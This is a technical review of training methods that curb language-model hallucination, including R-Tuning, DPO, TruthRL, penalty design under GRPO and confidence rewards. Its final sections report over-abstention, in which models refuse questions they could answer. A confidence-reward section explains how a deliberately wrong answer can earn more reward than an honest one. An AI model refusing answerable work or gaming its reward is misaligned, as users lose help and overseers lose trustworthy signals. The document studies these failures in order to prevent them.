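Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" for questions it cannot answer. The guess is the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples, and the model falls back on it when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

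They tested this with Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, every unfamiliar training question had the label B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. They also trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, while the model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more. For the third model, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, and its abstentions were unrelated to what it knew. A team that relabels data therefore has to put the "I don't know" labels on questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

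The same tendency affects reward models, which can give high scores to claims they cannot assess. Kang and colleagues reduced this by training the reward model on the language model's own answers, so that the unfamiliar examples were mostly false and had low scores. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, 64% of the claims in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% when the reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

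Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the 2024 result in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but explained it differently. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. Accuracy showed no such decline without the unknown facts.

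To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts and varied the names. Facts about entities with realistic names, such as a made-up city called Bergadena, caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Facts about random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb42 caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. The names should not have mattered if the model were learning to answer everything or running out of storage. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

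This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit that applies only to questions with ordinary names. The explanations also concern different errors, which can both occur in the same training run. Kang and colleagues describe what a model does with questions it could never answer, while Kaplan and colleagues describe why it starts failing questions it used to get right.

The distribution of new facts may matter more than their number. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute concerned people the model did not know, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it did know.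 Replacing a small share of the questions with ones about unknown people did little harm if the other questions on that attribute stayed in the data. When the researchers removed those other questions, the same number of unknown facts did severe damage.

The errors spread mainly through similar wording. In tests on reasoning, performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues also found that learning new facts reduced the model's attention to the name in the question, which may explain why it produced answers that fit the question's wording but not the person it named.

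### Training on what the model knows

If a model only needs to learn a format or style, a team can keep it from learning new facts by freezing some of its weights. Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers and trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts it already knew.

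If the model does need the new facts, self-distillation limits the side effects. The team first trains the model for one epoch on known facts and saves a frozen copy, the teacher. The rest of the training uses

loss = cross-entropy + λ × distance from the teacher's output probabilities

The distance is a KL divergence, so the extra term works much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. It reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the term. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. However, attention-only training scored lower on AlpacaEval, at 47.2%, compared with 50.5% for standard fine-tuning and 52.3% for self-distillation.

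Dang and colleagues offer a simpler option, KnownPatch, which saves some known examples for the end of training. In a run where 80% of the data was unknown, training on the known 20% last brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well.

A team can also soften the training targets or reweight the examples. An ordinary target gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that token. With a softer target of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model gives the token a probability of 0.8. *PRISM* (2026) describes softer targets and data filtering as ways to reduce the overconfidence that imitation causes. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which can be low for unfamiliar facts or zero to exclude an example entirely.

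Long demonstrations are harder to filter because most contain both familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore edit them claim by claim, using a method called Recall Rewrite. A second model splits the demonstration into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

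They applied this and several other methods to 3,468 demonstrations, trained Qwen3-4B on each version, and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the model itself (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Written by the model, then checked against Wikipedia (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
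| Original, without claims the model finds improbable (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original, without claims the model cannot recall (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own unchecked answers did not help, probably because they contained hallucinations. Recall Rewrite had the largest effect, eliminating about 7,000 unsupported claims but also 2,500 supported ones, mostly by making the model refuse half of the requests. The biographies it still wrote had about ten supported claims each, the same as before. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the normally trained model hallucinated, although on another test the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects. UNIT eliminated only about 2,900 unsupported claims but almost no supported ones, so it is the better choice for a team that cannot accept many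 more refusals.

The version of FActScore used in this experiment overstates the improvement because it counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite's score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but only 56.2% of the claims the model made were supported.

### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

Filtering removes unfamiliar questions from the data, but relabelling uses them to teach abstention. For short answers, the procedure has four steps:

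1. Sample several answers to each training question from the model.
2. Compare them with the reference answer.
3. If none is right, mark the question as unknown and replace its answer with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the relabelled questions together with the unchanged ones.

This procedure grew out of *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), whose main version differed slightly. It sampled one answer per question and kept the reference answer in every example, then added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. One variant sampled ten answers per question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose sampled answers had the highest entropy, so it could identify them without reference answers. Another variant replaced the reference answer, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) calls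 this version R-Tuning.

Taking several samples makes the labels more reliable. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the question will be labelled unknown half the time with one sample, but almost never with ten. However, labelling a question unknown only when every sample is wrong is a lenient standard. A question that the model gets right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being labelled known with ten samples, and the model then learns to answer a question it usually gets wrong. A team that wants the model to answer only when it is more than 50% sure could label a question known only when more than half of the samples are right.

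Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling on their half-Unknown dataset. Expressed as shares of all test questions, their results were:

| Label on Unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

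With early stopping, relabelling prevented about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. It also removed most of the harm from long training.

Zhang and colleagues found that R-Tuning also made models more likely to refuse questions with no valid answer. LLaMA-7B refused 97% of questions with false premises after R-Tuning, compared with 18% after normal fine-tuning. On ordinary questions, R-Tuning usually made the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were right. On one test in unfamiliar subject areas, however, their measure of this rose from 64.1 to 77.3 for LLaMA-13B but fell from 78.1 to 74.6 for LLaMA-7B.

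The labels describe the model as it was before training, so they become outdated as it changes. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls this "dynamic conflict". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice questions it answered most correctly and confidently. The model then did better on 69% of the questions it had initially got right less than half the time, though some of these gains may have been too small to turn an unknown fact into a known one. Where the model does become able to answer, an old "I don't know" label teaches it to refuse unnecessarily, which the paper names as a major cause of excessive refusals.

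Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it knew at the start, so labels that mark those facts as known can become wrong. One remedy is to train briefly on known examples, sample the answers again and only then assign the labels. Relabelling between epochs would keep the labels more current but require more sampling. Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the current model's answers, as Wei and colleagues do in *TruthRL*.

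### Building preference pairs

Unlike imitation, preference tuning can directly make a false answer less probable. It also suits long answers, where the team can rank whole responses by factual precision. Chen and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built their pairs as follows:

1. Sample ten responses to each of about 4,000 prompts.
2. Score the factual precision of each response with VeriScore.
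3. Discard any pair whose precision differs by 0.1 or less, or whose lengths differ by more than 10%.
4. From the remaining pairs, keep the one with the largest difference in precision. If no pair remains, drop the prompt.

Suppose the best response has a precision of 0.80 and 300 words, and the worst has 0.40 and 420 words. Their lengths differ too much, so a response with a precision of 0.75 and 390 words would replace the best one. Without the limit on length difference, the preferred responses would tend to be shorter, and the model could learn to write less instead of writing more accurately.

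The procedure produced 3,700 pairs. DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(r)/π_ref(r))])

where c is the chosen response, r the rejected one, π the current model's probability, π_ref the reference model's, and σ the logistic function. The coefficient β controls how far the model can move from the reference. Before any training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss treats each response as a whole, so when the chosen response has a precision of 0.75, its false claims gain along with its true ones.

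Chen, Asai and colleagues used a similar method with eight responses per prompt. Both groups also tried supervised fine-tuning on the most precise response to each prompt.

| Starting model | Measure | Start | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual precision | 45.0% | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supported claims per answer | 23.5 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons won against the starting model | n/a | 51.0% | 37.8% |
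| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, long answers | 61.9% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong over all questions, short answers | 60.6% | 60.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |

For Llama, DPO raised precision by 22.8 points and slightly increased the number of supported claims, yet a GPT-4o judge preferred the new model's answers in only 37.8% of comparisons. Neither precision nor detail level would have revealed this loss of quality. It probably occurred because the preference pairs were selected for accuracy, with no check that the answers were relevant or useful. A team could add that check by keeping only pairs in which a judge rates the chosen response at least as helpful as the rejected one.

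The improvement on Qwen3-8B was much smaller, at 8.5 points for long answers. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. When DPO began, supervised fine-tuning had already taught the Llama model to reason before answering. VeriScore also supplied both the training pairs and the final scores for Llama, so some of the gain may reflect VeriScore's errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured Qwen's long answers with a separate set-up. They attribute their weak results to the dataset, which still contains factual errors in the preferred answers and does not change as the model does. Both groups obtained lower hallucination rates with reinforcement learning than with DPO, although for Llama the difference in precision was only 0.3 points.

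### Adding a preference signal to pre-training

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of comparison earlier, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Their method targets specific false answers, whereas Sensitivity Dropout switches off unstable activations. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training text mentions brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as brand B's blue ones, the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand.

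To find such errors, they use beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the right answer, Yungay Province, came 29th among the model's 50 most probable answers. The researchers collect the 20 most frequent answers to each type of question and pair the true answer with five false ones drawn from this pool. The loss is

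loss = DPO loss + λ × next-token loss on the true answer

The second term is necessary because DPO only compares two probabilities. If the truth is very improbable to begin with, DPO can lower its loss by making the falsehood even less probable, without making the truth more probable. Despite the method's name, it uses pairs prepared in advance and does not score new rollouts. The experiments continued the training of existing base models.

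The table gives the accuracy of three models on PopQA.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO loss only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Most of Qwen's improvement came from training on the true answers, and the comparison with false ones added 8 to 10 points. The gain for Llama looks much larger, but its accuracy fell when it trained on true answers alone, which suggests that baseline's settings were poor. The full method raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 19.4% to 63.4%.

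These figures are weak evidence about hallucination on other subjects. Training used about 13,000 PopQA questions, each repeated three times, so the results are best read as memorisation of those facts. Even after this training, Qwen3-4B failed to answer 62% of the questions correctly, and the method does not train it to abstain.

Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in general ability, but Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1. Its MMLU score hardly changed, though MMLU is too broad to show whether the training impaired the model's recall of facts similar to the new ones, which is where Kaplan and colleagues found the most interference. A team that adds facts this way should therefore also test the model on similar facts that it recalled correctly beforehand and that the new training data leaves out.

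## Rewards and penalties for short answers

Unlike relabelled demonstrations and prepared preference pairs, the scores in reinforcement learning change as the model becomes able to answer different questions. For a short question with a reference answer, a grader labels each rollout right, wrong or abstained, and the team decides how many points each outcome gets.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

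p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

p > c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. With an ordinary right-or-wrong grader, c is 0 and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. If abstaining has a reward, a, the threshold is (a + c)/(1 + c), the same rule that the weights in the truthfulness score imply. With c = 1, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining raises the threshold to 75%, the same as for c = 3 without the reward.

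### One group of rollouts

GRPO converts these rewards into advantages. For example, if c = 1, a group of four rollouts with one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention gets rewards of +1, −1, −1 and 0, which have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.829. The second column of advantages gives the values when the abstention also scores −1.

| Rollout | Advantage if abstaining scores 0 | Advantage if abstaining scores −1 |
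|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Wrong (each) | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Abstained | +0.30 | −0.58 |

The update makes abstaining on this question more likely if an abstention scores 0, but discourages it exactly as much as answering wrongly if an abstention scores −1. The −1 score produces the same advantages as a 0–1 grader, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

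An abstention that scores 0 has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below zero, which happens when the share of right answers among the attempts is below c/(1 + c). GRPO therefore applies the break-even rule, using the group's success rate as an estimate of p. In the example, one attempt in three was right, which is below the 50% threshold. With two right answers and one wrong one, the abstention's advantage would be −0.30.

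A small group of attempts gives a poor estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, three attempts will include at most one right answer 35% of the time, and the update will then encourage abstention on a question the model should answer. This happens less often with larger groups.

### When a larger penalty changes nothing

A team that still sees too many wrong answers may want to raise c. Consider a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and let f be the share of wrong answers. The mean reward is −cf and the standard deviation is c√(f(1 − f)), so the advantages are

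abstained: √(f/(1 − f))

wrong: −√((1 − f)/f)

The penalty c cancels out, so in a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether c is 1 or 100. Groups like this come mostly from questions the model cannot answer, where a team would expect a larger penalty to matter most. A bonus for abstaining cancels in the same way, and so does the penalty in a group of right and wrong answers with no abstentions.

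The size of c matters only when a group contains all three outcomes. In the example group, it has these effects:

| Penalty c | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |
| 9 | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.89 |

Raising c from 1 to 9 hardly changes the advantage of a wrong answer. It mainly shrinks the gap between answering correctly and abstaining, from 1.21 to 0.21, so the model gains less from finding the right answer.

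*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related distortion in models that rarely answer. Most groups then contain at most one answer. In a group of eight, a lone right answer gets +2.65 and a lone wrong one gets −2.65, whatever the value of c. Training therefore acts as if c were 1, which sets the effective threshold for answering at 50%. If c = 9 and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it should abstain under the break-even rule, but training makes it more likely to answer.

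Before tuning the penalty c, a team should therefore count how many groups contain all three outcomes. If few do, it can switch to a variant such as Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is then 0.75c and each wrong answer's is −0.25c. Raising c now strengthens the penalty as intended, but a large c also lets hard questions dominate the updates, so a value that was harmless under GRPO may be too high.

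### TruthRL

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses GRPO with the simplest version of this reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. In one setting the models had no documents, and in the other each question came with up to 50 web pages. A language model graded their answers against reference answers. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

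The comparison included several other methods. For R-Tuning, the researchers relabelled the questions that the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning used the same test but trained the model on its own reasoning. RLHF used a reward model, and RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback) encouraged the model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. The binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, as shares of all questions:

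| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

On CRAG, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions and also raised accuracy. The binary reward produced the highest accuracy but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL's accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the binary reward's, but its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower, so it avoided more than five wrong answers for each right one lost. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts and were not part of the training, accuracy was 10.6 points lower and the rate of wrong answers 22.1 points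 lower, or about two wrong answers avoided for each right one lost. That is still a good trade if right and wrong answers matter equally, but much less favourable than on CRAG.

TruthRL abstained mostly on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and gave a wrong answer 15.5% of the time, while the models trained with supervised fine-tuning or the binary reward were wrong nearly every time. Its result on the full set also held under three different judge models, with wrong answers between 18.2% and 20.2%.

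Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The changes go in the direction the break-even rule predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but they judge by a truthfulness score, right minus wrong answers, that uses the same weights as that reward. The bonus of 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points, so it would be the better choice for a team that considers a wrong answer at least 1.7 times as bad as a right answer is good.

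Two further experiments suggest that it is important to score the current model's answers. In one, the researchers used the 256 samples to list questions the model did not know before training, and rewarded abstention on those. This lowered the truthfulness score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7, probably because the list went out of date as the model learned. In the other, they used DPO on preference pairs, which left the rate of wrong answers at 43.7%. Building new pairs from the updated model brought the rate down to 29.5% after three rounds, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

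### Raising the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested penalties from 0 to 20. They used Dr. GRPO, so c did not cancel. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, it answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

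For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 lowered wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and right answers from 88.6% to 87.6%, avoiding about five wrong answers for each right one lost. A penalty of 10 lowered wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven right answers for each wrong one avoided, so the smaller penalty is better unless a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

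Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient if users differ in how much risk they accept. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the penalty stated in its prompt, drawing a random value for each training problem. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over a range where the separate models differed by 34. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar experiment with the confidence threshold in the prompt. The threshold had little effect, and the model tended to abstain too often even when the threshold was zero. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes RLEC, a newer method for training models to follow such instructions.

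### Rewards for stated confidence

A team can also serve different users with one model by training it to answer every question and state its confidence. The team can then apply the break-even rule after training, for instance by showing only answers with at least 75% confidence. This works only if the stated confidence is honest, so honest reporting has to earn the highest expected reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by subtracting a Brier score from the reward for a right answer:

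reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the average value of (q − y)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. When q = p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

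This second property depends on the reward for correctness. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly states 40% confidence loses 0.24 on average, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. Adding 1 for a right answer fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. A deliberate error would still score better than an honest answer under the logarithmic score whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%.

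Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
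|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On other datasets, it halved the error compared with the correctness-only reward, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still too high for a confidence threshold to indicate accuracy reliably. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that the prompt requested. Adding the same request to the correctness-only model's prompt only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps this reward and adds a confidence estimate from the reasoning that precedes the answer.

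*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated confidence without training its answers. The model first writes an answer, which the program treats as fixed, and then states its confidence from 0 to 10. Only the confidence statement affects the update. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence as a probability, kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithm stays finite. This reward is also highest on average when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. Because the answer is fixed, the model cannot raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

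After training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 59% to 86%. On medical questions outside the training data, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, it was about the same, at 0.293 compared with 0.282 before training, though confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

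Neither method reduces false answers much by itself. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the Brier term was wrong on 37.9% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 37.0% for the correctness-only model. To reduce false answers, a team has to withhold or clearly mark the low-confidence ones. As with checkpoints, the team should choose the confidence threshold on one set of questions and report the results on another.

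Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to state its confidence works better than training it to abstain. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained to abstain, with one trained to state its confidence in the style of Damani and colleagues. The two approaches performed equally well when wrong answers were not penalised, but Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher at every penalty tested.

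### Lost refusals and unanswerable questions

Both kinds of reward depend on each training question having a right answer. Users also ask questions that have none, and training only on answerable questions can make a model worse at recognising unanswerable ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell.

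To remedy this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by deleting a necessary fact, making it vague, adding an impossible condition, referring to something the problem did not mention or removing the question itself. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the average of the rest is given. Without the starting number, many answers are possible. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained with unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

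The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
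| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The arrows compare ordinary training with training on the 10% mixture. The effect carried over from mathematics to factual questions. However, all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the results do not show how often the models refused factual questions they could have answered.

The right proportion of unanswerable problems depends on how well the model can recognise them. Suppose it cannot, and they make up a share u of the training data. Abstaining then has an expected reward of u, and answering has an expected reward of (1 − u)p, where p is the model's chance of answering an answerable problem correctly. Answering is therefore better only if p is above u/(1 − u). This threshold is 1% when u is 1%, 11% when u is 10% and 100% when u is 50%. Shi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. A share of 1% had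 little effect on refusals, while 50% lowered average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The quality of the unanswerable problems also matters. When two of the researchers checked a sample, only 87% of o3-mini's changes met their criteria. The reward also gives no credit for abstaining on a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model, so guessing on such problems still earns more reward on average. A team that wants to discourage this guessing as well could combine unanswerable questions with a penalty for wrong answers.

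### Over-abstention

The main failure of these methods is over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could answer. It is easy to miss because the usual measures improve. Wrong answers become rarer, and an average reward that started negative rises towards zero as the model stops answering. Once every rollout in a group abstains, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

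Che and colleagues explain why a model may then fail to recover. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question. The effect of the reward on the internal score that determines s is proportional to

s(1 − s) × [p(1 + c) − c]

The second factor is the expected reward for answering. The first factor is 0.25 when s, the probability of answering, is 50%, but only 0.0001 when s is 0.01%. Once a model has almost stopped answering, training therefore barely encourages it to start again, even on questions it could answer correctly. The KL penalty does little to help, because the gradient that moves the model back towards the original also contains the first factor.

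They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that a model that answered everything would lose points on average. The model began each response by choosing either to answer or to refuse. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, which shows that penalties on hard questions had taught it to refuse in general.

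This experiment shows that a collapse can happen, but the researchers chose conditions that made it likely. In TruthRL, Qwen2.5 7B without retrieval started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on CRAG, so answering everything would probably have lost points there too, yet the model still got 24.9% right after training. A negative average reward is a warning sign, not proof that the model will collapse. A team can check for it before training by dividing the starting model's right answers by its wrong ones on the training questions. The result is the largest penalty c at which the average reward is not negative. For Llama on CRAG with retrieval, the ratio is 48.8/43.5, or 1.12, so the average reward is positive at c = 1 and negative at c = 3.

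The monitor can detect over-abstention during training by measuring how often the model abstains on questions that the starting model answered correctly, and how accurate it is when the prompt requires a best guess. Some of the test questions should come from subjects not covered by this training. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83.0% of them before this training. When trained with TruthRL instead, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

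The grader is one of the first things to check. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A grader that rejects valid answers makes answering look riskier than it is, and the effect grows with c. The GPT-5-mini judge that marked 8.5% of correct answers as wrong would raise the break-even threshold from 50% to about 55% at c = 1, and from 90% to about 98% at c = 9.

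If the grader is sound, the team can lower c or adjust the advantages. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with TruthRL's reward and adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is now the share of right answers among the group's attempts. The abstention's advantage therefore falls by 1 if all the attempts are right and rises by 1 if all are wrong. *TIAR* adds this term after GRPO has calculated the advantages, because adding it to the reward would change the group's mean and standard deviation. In the example group with one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention, changing the reward would reduce the right answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35.

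The benefit of this adjustment is uncertain, because it gave better abstention scores than TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and each result came from a single training run. It also cannot help once all the rollouts abstain, because s is then undefined.

A model that abstains too often sometimes recovers without intervention. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment with c = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. But when Che and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, it refused nearly everything for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. A team should therefore decide beforehand how many steps it will wait before returning to an earlier checkpoint.

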